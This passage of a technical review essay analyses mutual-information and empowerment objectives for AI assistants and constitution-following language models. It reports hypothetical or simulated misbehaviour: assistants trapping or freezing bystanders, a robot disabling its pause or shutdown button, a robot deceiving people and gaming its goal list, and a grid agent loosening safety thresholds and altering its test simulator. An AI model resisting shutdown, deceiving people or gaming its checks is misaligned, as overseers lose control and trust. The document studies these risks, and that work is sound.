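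These measures partly reflect the length of the suggestions. The new assistant's suggestions were 47% shorter, but participants deleted only 26% fewer characters from each one they accepted. If accepted suggestions were about average length for each assistant, participants deleted roughly 22% of the new assistant's accepted text and 16% of the baseline's. They also accepted fewer of the new assistant's suggestions, about 17 each compared with 21 for the baseline. People may well prefer an assistant that interrupts less and writes less, but without a baseline that made similarly short suggestions, the study can't show whether they liked where the new assistant stopped or just that it stopped sooner. The study also didn't report whether participants solved more problems.

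Ellis and colleagues ran all their experiments on competitive programming problems, and they note that ordinary code may need a better estimate of predictability. They also acknowledge that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it power-seeking, but argue that their method avoids this because it focuses on collaboration with people.

### What happens to other people

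All these assistants serve one person. Salge and Polani had pointed out that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so if one agent controls it fully, another has none. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested the consequences for a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). Their environments are five-by-five grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user.

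They measure the bystander's loss as

D_B = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B adds up the bystander's three-step effective empowerment over an episode. A positive D_B counts as disempowerment. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened:

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
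|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues summarise the result as 27–56% of environments, but that range covers only assistants that maximise empowerment. The range across both objectives is 27–96%, so inferring the user's goal did not protect the bystander.

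The percentages include any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would cause a loss in about half of the layouts. The figures for empowerment therefore show that harm to bystanders is common, but not that the objective tends to cause it. The random assistant is also an odd baseline. In the last row it can presumably freeze the bystander at random, so a trained assistant would look better if it froze the bystander less often.

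The estimate also differs from the definition. The program tries each possible first move, lets everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and records where the bystander ends up. Because the assistant also moves at random, the estimate can miss the threat from an assistant that would block the bystander's path whenever the bystander approached.

Yang and colleagues describe how the losses arose in the worst layouts. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never had a goal there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. The assistants were not rewarded for hurting the bystander, but their reward did not take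 the bystander's options into account.

Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing caused fewer losses under the empowerment objective because the objective's estimate already assumes a randomly moving bystander, which gives the assistant less reason to stop them. This explanation may not be right, because a bystander who moves at random adds noise to the effects of the user's actions, and freezing the bystander would remove that noise.

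They also tried to fix the problem by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts in which each person had to collect a key before entering a goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly.

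Yang and colleagues reply that an assistant that accepts this drawback may fit society's values better, though they leave open whose interests should take priority. Giving everyone equal weight is only one choice, and the assistant must know what actions each bystander can take. Knowing this may be realistic for two people in a small grid, but it is much harder when the assistant's actions affect many people it knows little about.

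## Why influence, legible goals and achieved goals come apart

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment gives them more ways to affect the world, but the person may not want any of those effects. A designer could instead reward the assistant when the course of events depends on the person's goal, or when the person can attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these standards are ordered by strength. If a person can reliably attain their goals, then events must reveal those goals and the person must have influence, but neither implication holds in reverse.

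### Four quantities

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches. They want to enter one of the four rooms, each equally likely, and they have three steps. In each step they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot that doesn't know which room they want decides whether the doors or the switches work.

The person's capability C(g) is the probability that they would attain goal g if they pursued it. Individual power combines the capabilities for all N candidate goals:

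individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If the person can enter any of the four rooms with certainty, their individual power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Although its unit is the bit, individual power is not a mutual information.

Goal revelation is the mutual information I(G;ξ) between the person's goal G and the sequence of states ξ that follows. It can't exceed log₂ N, which is 2 bits here.

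Directed information measures the influence of the person's actions on events. Ordinary mutual information would be misleading, because people react to what they see. Imagine a machine that shows three coin flips in turn, and a person who writes down the previous flip at each step. Their notes and the flips share 2 bits of mutual information, but the person has influenced nothing. Directed information asks at each step how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, beyond what the earlier states reveal:

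I(A→ξ) = Σ I(A₁…A_t; S_t | S₀…S_{t−1}).

For the person copying coin flips, directed information is zero. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, credit the present definition to James Massey in 1990 and say its main use is finding the capacity of channels with feedback.

The last quantity, capacity, is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce. This version of empowerment lets the person react to events, whereas the original definition fixes their actions in advance.

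### The chain of inequalities

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ capacity,

where B is a minimum calculated from individual power.

The first inequality comes from Fano's inequality, which turns an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. Suppose an observer watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. (This requires that no course of events attains two goals.) If the person attains whichever of the four goals they pursue 90% of the time, the guess is wrong at most 10% of the time. To remove the observer's uncertainty, someone would have to tell them whether the guess was wrong, which takes 0.469 bits, and, in the 10% of cases where it was, which of the other three goals was right. The total is at most 0.627 bits, so events must have revealed at least 1.373 of the 2 bits. In general,

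B = log₂ N − H₂(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^(individual power)/N,

and B is zero when this error rate is no better than random guessing. B rises with individual power, so a robot that maximises individual power raises a guaranteed minimum of goal revelation. It doesn't necessarily maximise goal revelation itself.

The second inequality is due to Massey. The robot doesn't know the goal, so the goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The directed information then splits into two parts:

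I(A→ξ) = I(G;ξ) + I(A→ξ | G).

The second part is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of choosing between two routes by tossing a coin. This part can't be negative, so directed information is at least as large as goal revelation.

The third inequality holds because capacity is a maximum over all possible behaviours, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

If the person pursues their goal without randomness, I(A→ξ | G) is zero and all their influence reveals the goal. But they may still reveal little, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, events can reveal at most one bit about the goal.

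### Seven useless switches

Suppose the robot turns on the switches and locks the doors. At each step the person can flip one of seven switches or none, so there are eight distinguishable results. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so capacity is 9 bits. But if the person wants to enter a room and tries a locked door, nothing happens.

If the robot instead unlocks the doors and turns off the switches, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 possible sequences of events, or 3.70 bits.

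| What works | Capacity | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximises capacity would choose the switches. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but that would reveal at most 2 bits and wouldn't open a door.

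Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this criticism to research on assistance through empowerment in general. The criticism seems weaker against assistants rewarded for effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. If someone only tries doors, their effective empowerment is zero when the switches work and 2 bits when the doors work, so the assistant would unlock the doors. The problem could return if the person idly played with the switches, since their actions would have visible effects.

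### A scrambled interface

The second counterexample has two goals, say coffee and tea. A machine delivers the drink the person wants 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down in the same way for both. The drink identifies the goal and a breakdown reveals nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the machine's wires, so that a person who asks for coffee gets tea and vice versa. The drink still identifies the goal, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90% to zero.

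This is relabelling invariance applied to a person's goals. The proof holds for any number of equally likely goals, so no formula based only on how much is revealed about a person's goals can guarantee that the person achieves any of them.

The example assumes the person keeps asking in the same way. After getting tea a few times, most people would press the other button and get their coffee. The result is more worrying when the choice can't be repeated, when the scrambling keeps changing, or when the assistant acts on cues the person doesn't consciously control.

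Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a second minimum for goal revelation, which an operator could calculate from records of a deployed system. It allows goals to overlap. Let P be the share of interactions in which the person attains the goal they pursue, and let K be the average number of candidate goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not. Then K/N is the success rate one would expect by chance, and

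I(G;ξ) ≥ P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)].

They suggest using this to monitor how much power a system's users retain. However, applying it to the drinks machine shows that the number alone can mislead:

| Machine | Success rate | Goal revelation | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Minimum from interaction records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly wired | 90% | 0.9 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.654 bits |
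| Swapped | 0% | 0.9 bits | 0 bits | 0.862 bits |

The swapped machine gets the higher score because never reaching its goal is further from chance (45%) than reaching it 90% of the time. An operator would therefore also need to check whether P is above or below K/N. The paper does point out the sign of this difference. It also advises against training on this measure, because training on it would corrupt it.

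### How often the measures agree

The two counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person takes one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal.

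The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the minimum from individual power was 0.274 bits. Capacity and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the minimum from individual power had the same best state in 41.8%.

Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, not half the time as the paper's coin-flip comparison implies. The disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest minimum was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

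The setting favours agreement because it lacks both problems from the counterexamples. Every outcome is a candidate goal, so there is nothing like the useless switches, and nothing scrambles the outcomes. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. Real environments have far more of both, and most of what a person can change in them is unrelated to their goals.

### A keyboard with its keys rearranged

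Reddy and colleagues had met the relabelling problem earlier, in their example of the keyboard with permuted keys. Let X be the user's command, S the current state and S′ the next one. Permuting the keys leaves the natural measure of control, I(X;S′|S), unchanged, so they added I(S;X) to penalise the noisier commands they expected from users of an unintuitive interface. The sum is

[H(X) − H(X|S)] + [H(X|S) − H(X|S,S′)] = H(X) − H(X|S,S′) = I(X;S,S′).

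The noise in the user's commands, H(X|S), cancels out of this sum. Suppose someone copies text on a keyboard with four keys, and the text uses all four letters equally often. A practised typist always presses the right key, so the added term is 2 bits and the control term is zero. A confused typist presses keys at random, so the added term is zero and the control term is 2 bits. The total is 2 bits in both cases. The objective penalises confusion only if confusion narrows the range of commands people use or makes the effects of those commands harder to tell apart. The assumption about noise therefore doesn't solve the keyboard problem by itself.

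The method still did fairly well in experiments. On 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier studies of keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well users did, and they were predictive in four of five domains. In one set of Lunar Lander games, the correlation was at first strongly negative. To prevent crashes, the assistant had been ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next state but increased it over later ones. When Reddy and colleagues replaced the next state with the last state of the game, the correlation became positive. They knew this change was necessary because they had the true scores, which a designer using the method wouldn't have. They acknowledge that the designer has to know how soon users want their commands to take effect.

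In another test of the method, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target after the program had rotated the direction of the mouse's movements. The program tried up to 30 angles per person, using only estimated mutual information to choose between them. People did much better with the angles it learned than with random ones, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance. It isn't certain why the method worked. One possible reason is that people sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen with awkward rotations, and different commands can have the same effect there. The brief training of the estimator may also have favoured simple relationships between commands and movements.

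The program tended to settle on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees. People can easily learn to use an inverted mouse, so the 180-degree rotation did little harm here. But the result shows that another mapping can score as well on the objective as the intended one if people find it easy to reverse.

### Rewarding attainable goals

Individual power avoids the relabelling problem without any assumption about noise, because it measures whether pursuing a goal leads to that goal. When someone swaps the wires of the drinks machine, both capabilities fall to zero. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) introduces the measure and proposes it as the basis of an AI system's objective. The system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one, but it doesn't try to infer what a person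 wants.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the formula from axioms. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, and it must follow from the capabilities in the possible next states. It must be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, and 1 only when they have already reached it. Several formulas satisfy these conditions. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, which is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay.

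The axioms for individual power require it to treat all goals alike, rise with each capability, ignore unreachable goals and add up across independent situations. They also favour reliability: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. For example, suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. Capacity is 1 bit in both cases. With ζ = 2, the preferred value, individual power is 1 bit for the certain outcomes and zero for the coin tosses.

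The reliability axiom is a value judgement that someone could reasonably reject. With ζ = 2, a person with a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 10% chance of attaining another has more power than a person with a 50% chance of each, even if both want the goal that the first person has only a 10% chance of attaining.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power),

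where the sum runs over people and the number ξ (unrelated to the course of events above) sets the aversion to inequality. If two people have one bit each and ξ = 1, no gain to one of them can make up for the other losing their bit. This protects a bystander more strongly than adding up everyone's empowerment does. The full objective also takes account of future power and uncertainty. The robot maximises it "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always, because the measure probably misses some aspects of power.

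They expect several useful behaviours. For example, the robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. In their model, the best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options, whereas a robot that maximised capacity would keep adding more. The robot would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%, asking once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again lowers it slightly.

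The experimental evidence is limited. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside without knowing where the person wanted to go. They call for tests with real people in larger environments and for independent attempts to find flaws.

### Predicted side effects

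Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would sometimes refuse to let people pause it. In their model, a working pause button adds one bit to the person's power, but pressing it takes away the robot's help. When that help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the robot in their simulation leaves the button working only if the chance of a press at each opportunity is below about one in eleven. The robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because the loss of help would be permanent.

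This figure may understate the problem, because the calculation raises the number of bits to a power, while the objective is exponential in the number of bits. With the exponential formula, and the parameters for inequality between people and over time both set to 1, the limit falls to about one in a thousand. In either version, the robot tolerates being paused less as it helps more, so the systems people depend on most may be the hardest to pause.

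Heitzig and Potham predict that, as another side effect, the robot might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose several neighbours would each help maintain a shared well only if they expected the others to help. If none of them expects this, the robot could increase everyone's power by telling each that the others have already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between people's beliefs and the robot's own predictions of behaviour. They also warn that the robot could gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

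They argue that these effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But that total comes from the robot's own measure, so the argument depends on the measure capturing what matters about power. Someone who has been deceived or can't turn off a machine might reasonably disagree that it does.

### Who chooses the goals

The measure also depends on how the designer divides the world into goals. Suppose the designer lists eight goals for different kinds of coffee and one for leaving the building. If the person can attain all nine, their individual power is 3.17 bits. Locking the exit lowers it to 3 bits, while breaking the coffee machine lowers it to zero. A robot maximizing this measure would therefore lock the exit if the alternative were breaking the coffee machine.

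A robot that can influence the list could exploit this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham also worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate sets of goals. They consider counting every possible continuation of events as a goal, which would remove the choice. But in the hall, the switches allow 512 courses of events and the doors only 13, so the robot would again turn on the switches and lock the doors.

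## Training a language model to follow written principles

A robot that serves a person's hidden goals needs someone to list the goals in advance, but a language model can receive its instructions in writing. In self-supervised alignment with mutual information (SAMI), Fränken and colleagues treat a written constitution as the latent variable and train the model so that its responses depend more strongly on the constitution.

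### Pairing constitutions with responses

SAMI works as follows:

1. A language model writes some principles and an opposite for each. In the dialogue experiment, the opposite of giving detailed, insightful answers is giving vague ones, and the opposite of declining harmful requests is answering everything regardless of law or ethics.
2. The program builds constitutions by choosing one version of each principle. Two principles give four constitutions.
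3. For each query, the program draws two constitutions, and the model answers under each.
4. The program computes the probability of each answer under each constitution.
5. It updates the model so that each answer becomes likelier under its own constitution than under the other, and each constitution favours its own answer.

The target is I(Y;C|X), the mutual information between the response Y and the constitution C given the query X. With K constitutions per query, training maximises the average over j of

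½ log₂ [ π(y_j|x,c_j) / ((1/K) Σ_k π(y_j|x,c_k)) ] + ½ log₂ [ π(y_j|x,c_j) / ((1/K) Σ_k π(y_k|x,c_j)) ],

where π is the model's probability and y_j is its response under constitution c_j. The first half is InfoNCE with the model's own probabilities as scores. It holds the response fixed and compares constitutions. The second half holds the constitution fixed and compares responses.

Suppose the constitutions are "be brief" and "be lengthy", and someone asks how to remove a wine stain:

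| | Probability under "be brief" | Probability under "be lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, written under "be brief" | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Long answer, written under "be lengthy" | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The matching constitution has 75% of the total probability in the first row and 67% in the second. The matching answer has 67% of the total in the "be brief" column and 75% in the "be lengthy" column. The loss is the average of −log₂ of these four shares, which is 0.5 bits, so the estimated mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Whole responses have far smaller probabilities than these, but the loss depends only on their ratios.

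The program runs three rounds. Each round starts from the original model and trains it on responses written by the previous round's model. In the first two experiments, the last round updates the model only six times, on a total of 768 examples.

### Doing the opposite of every principle

Now take a model that has the two constitutions the wrong way round:

| | Probability under "be brief" | Probability under "be lengthy" |
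|---|---|---|
| Long answer, written under "be brief" | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Short answer, written under "be lengthy" | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The four shares are again 75%, 67%, 67% and 75%, and the loss is again 0.5 bits. The loss treats an answer as correct for a constitution if the model wrote it under that constitution, whatever the answer is like. This is relabelling invariance applied to constitutions. Four constitutions can be paired with four matching styles of response in 24 ways, and all 24 can reach the same loss, although the trainer wants only one of them.

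Whether training teaches a model to follow its constitution or to do the opposite depends on the base model's initial tendencies. Suppose the base model writes a short answer 60% of the time under "be brief" and 40% of the time under "be lengthy". Both answers then fit their constitutions in 36% of training pairs, and both contradict them in 16%. In the rest, the two answers are equally long or equally short. Training strengthens the more common pattern, so the model should learn the intended reading. If the base model's 60% and 40% rates were reversed, the 36% and 16% would be too, and training would strengthen the opposite reading. The mutual information is 0.029 bits in both cases, so measuring it before training would not reveal the problem.

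Fränken and colleagues say that they assume a weak initial link between principles and behaviour, which is reasonable for a model trained on a great deal of human text. To strengthen the link, they included in the response-generation prompt an example in which a user thanked the model for following the principles. For dialogue queries, they also discarded responses that began with "I'm sorry", to avoid training the model to be evasive.

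Even when the model interprets every principle correctly, following a principle lowers the loss just as much as following its opposite. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the model lowers its loss equally by suggesting a locksmith under the harmless constitution and by giving instructions under the constitution whose principles include disregarding the law. SAMI therefore trains steerability, the tendency to follow the constitution in the prompt, and someone still has to choose a good constitution. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could help train models to follow harmful principles, but they think it more likely to help developers steer models and protect them from misuse.

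### Three experiments

The first experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small model without instruction tuning, on the opening questions of recorded dialogues. Claude Opus wrote the principles. GPT-4 then judged which of two responses better followed the constitution that required both helpfulness and harmlessness. After three rounds, the trained model beat the base model on 66% of helpfulness queries and 77% of harmlessness queries.

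The comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version with ordinary instruction tuning, was closer. The abstract gives win rates of 55% to 57%, but the results section gives 54% for helpful queries and 57% for harmless ones. With 250 queries of each kind, the standard error is about three percentage points, so 54% is not clearly above chance. The paper's conclusion that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning is too strong, especially since the same small model lost to the instruction-tuned one in the second experiment.

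That experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and compared a weak writer of principles with a strong one:

| Trained model | Principles written by | Wins against its own base model | Wins against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

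Changing the writer of the principles made little difference, which suggests that a weak model can write usable principles for a stronger one. Mixtral's wins over the instruction-tuned model are less impressive than they look, because Mixtral is larger and was already slightly ahead before training.

The third experiment trained Llama-3-70B on 15 summarising styles and their opposites, from concise and objective to poetic and piratical, then tested it on those styles and five new ones, such as satirical and motivational. The trained model beat its base model 60% of the time on the familiar styles and 63% on the new ones. When it could reason about the constitution before summarising, the figures were 68% and 67%. This is the best evidence that SAMI teaches more than an arbitrary marker for each style, since such markers would not be expected to improve summaries in styles the model was not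 trained on.

Some of the dialogue responses, however, contain something like a marker. The constitution specified "detailed and insightful" responses, and the trained model described its pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", though the recipe was almost the same as the base model's. Repeating the constitution's wording makes a response easier to match to its constitution, and may also impress a judge looking for the principles.

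Training also made dialogue responses longer, which Fränken and colleagues attribute to the half of the loss that compares responses. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, they corrected the dialogue win rates by averaging the win rate among responses longer than the base model's with the win rate among the rest. For summaries, including concision as a principle in the constitution prevented the increase in length. More seriously, long training could produce gibberish. They made few updates to avoid this, after finding in early tests that a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour did not help.

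The estimated mutual information rose in all three experiments, as expected, since training optimised it. In the first two, the evaluation contrasted four constitutions, so the estimate could not exceed log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The base model already scored 1.27 on helpful queries and 1.91 on harmless ones. Fränken and colleagues don't state the unit, but it is presumably bits, because the maximum in natural units would be 1.39. The estimate for harmless queries could therefore rise by at most 0.09 bits, yet the win rate improved most on those queries. On summaries, Mistral-7B began at only 0.10, yet its win rate ended at about the same level. The estimate is thus a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

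Another reason not to read much into the increase is that the estimate can rise when the true mutual information cannot. Fränken and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so each constitution produced one fixed response to each query. If the four responses all differ from one another, even by a word, an ideal observer can tell which constitution produced which, and the true mutual information for those responses is already 2 bits, the maximum for four constitutions. A rising estimate then means only that the model's own probabilities separate the responses more sharply. Tschannen and colleagues had similarly seen the estimate rise for invertible image encoders, although the true value could not.

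### Wider tasks and editorial policies

If SAMI teaches steerability, its benefit should appear only when a judge looks for the principles. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2025) found this pattern. Govande trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,663 prompts from areas such as coding, mathematics and roleplay, with two principles per prompt. He compared SAMI with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen responses, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When GPT-4 judged how well responses followed the principles, SAMI beat DPO 57.5% of the time and supervised fine-tuning 58.15% of the time. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing any principles, all three methods won between 49% and 51% of their comparisons.

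The study also shows how much SAMI depends on its starting point. Govande first tried to train the base model on its own responses, but the signal was too weak. He then used responses from the model's instruction-tuned version, so some of what the base model learned came from earlier human-guided training.

In a second experiment, he trained Mistral-7B on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

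| Attempts allowed per problem | Gain from SAMI | Gain from supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 5% |

The principles were to think step by step and to write in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. Govande suggests that SAMI did poorly because its loss gives both principles equal weight, although only step-by-step thinking helps to solve the problems. In terms of mutual information, each of two independent yes/no principles can contribute at most one bit, and the use of LaTeX is probably easier to make recognisable than step-by-step thinking. Supervised fine-tuning also had the advantage of using only responses to the desired principles, so its training data included information that SAMI's loss leaves out, namely which side of each principle was better.

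In ENIGMA, a project on a broadcaster's editorial policies, Seneque and colleagues added SAMI's comparison to reinforcement learning. The main reward was for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. A smaller reward, based on InfoNCE, favoured responses that matched their own principle better than two other principles, and a penalty limited how far the model's internal representations moved. The researchers ran the method with two sets of principles, both using the same editorial policies as positive principles. The negative principles were simple negations in one set, while in the other a model had rewritten them to describe different procedures.

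| Training | GPQA (science questions) | TruthfulQA | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 38.1% | not reported |
| Format reward only | 14.1% | 36.1% | −0.03 bits |
| Format reward plus random noise | 18.3% | 33.9% | 0.01 bits |
| ENIGMA, rewritten negatives | 20.5% | 50.2% | 0.14 bits |
| ENIGMA, simple negations | 23.7% | 24.0% | 0.15 bits |

The two ENIGMA runs ended with nearly the same estimated information, out of a possible 1.58 bits, but truthfulness rose by 12 points in one and fell by 14 in the other. Seneque and colleagues conclude that what the information is about matters more than how much of it there is. They had also scored each set of principles before training, and the higher-scoring set did better on TruthfulQA. With only two sets to compare, this is weak support for the score. The training comparisons also appear to use only the positive principles,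 so it is unclear how the wording of the negative ones could have caused the difference.

The benchmark gains look weaker in detail than in the headline figures. All of the GPQA scores are below the 25% that random guessing would achieve on four-option questions, and some of the improvement may come from giving answers in a form the grading program could read. Adding random noise to the format reward raised the GPQA score by about four points, although nothing in that run rewarded the model for matching the principles in its prompts. On TruthfulQA, the grading program compares the wording of a response with a list of reference answers that includes "I have no comment". The better ENIGMA model gave that reply when asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds.

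### Personalisation with a fixed reward

The most direct successor to SAMI is MIPO, which replaces the constitution with a description of the user. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain random variables, which might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a 12-year-old. MIPO generates one response with the right description of the user and another with a random description or none, then trains the model with DPO, treating the first response as preferred. Like SAMI, it needs no human judgement of the responses.

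Nam and colleagues show that the best reward for distinguishing the two kinds of response is proportional to

log [ π_ref(y|x,c) / π_ref(y|x) ],

where c describes the user and π_ref is the original model, which stays fixed during training. This is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the user's description, given the query. They expected a fixed reward to be harder to exploit than one computed from the model in training, which can change its own probabilities. A new private code would earn nothing, because the original model doesn't associate it with any particular user. The same is true of a reversal, unless the original model already had it.

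A fixed reward can still favour superficial responses. Suppose the original model opens with "Since you have a doctorate in mathematics" 20% of the time when given that description of the user, and once in 10,000 times when given no description. That opening adds about 11 bits to the reward, even if the explanation that follows is the same for everyone.

The next table gives win rates averaged over three personalisation tests. In each test, a language model judged the trained model's responses against responses that users had chosen or GPT-4o had written.

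| Model | Prompting only | Reinforcement learning on its own mutual information | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4% | 78.6% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3% | 36.3% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 63.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

Nam and colleagues argue that the weak results of reinforcement learning support keeping the reward fixed. But SAMI also computes its scores from the model in training, and it did nearly as well as MIPO on four of the five models. It did so even though MIPO's figures come from whichever way of choosing the rejected responses worked best. MIPO's advantage over reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on contrasting pairs of existing responses rather than from the fixed reward. On the largest model in the table, the best method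 (76.3%) was reinforcement learning that combined mutual information with an AI judge's score. So a changing reward may do little harm, or even help, when another reward measures quality.

MIPO also worked on a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it beat the prompted version in 54% to 62% of comparisons, according to four AI judges. Nam and colleagues note that the training signal depends on what the model can already do, and that it may be too weak when the user descriptions are similar. In two of the three tests, the descriptions were partly artificial, because GPT-4o inferred them from responses that users had chosen or rejected.

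Other work uses mutual information differently. *InfoPO* (2025) also presents alignment as maximising mutual information, but it still trains the model on preference data. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses an information bottleneck to compress a user's past interactions into a representation of their preferences.

### How much information a safe objective needs

All these methods strengthen the link between a written text and a model's behaviour, but none adds information about people's wishes to the text. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective would need to contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. In their model, the true reward r* represents what the designer wants, and the agent maximises a proxy r̂, which the designer might derive from human feedback, a constitution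 or both. If the proxy depends on the true reward only through a message of k bits, the data-processing inequality implies that I(r*;r̂) is at most k bits.

Some objectives score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

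Their main theorem states that if the agent's average true reward reaches a safety threshold V, then

I(r*;r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V‖q),

where D(V‖q) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. The number q is close to the true reward that the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for its variance. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome.

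The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. In the simplest case, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group is attainable. The proxy must rank a safe outcome first in every group. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with the others, and the bits needed for each group add up.

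For example, if V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the divergence is 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short book. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes, assuming that specifying a single outcome (a complete record of future prompts, data and logs) might take terabytes. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so it reaches terabytes only if an arbitrary objective would do almost unimaginably badly. The theorem shows that the requirement can be enormous, but its size in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

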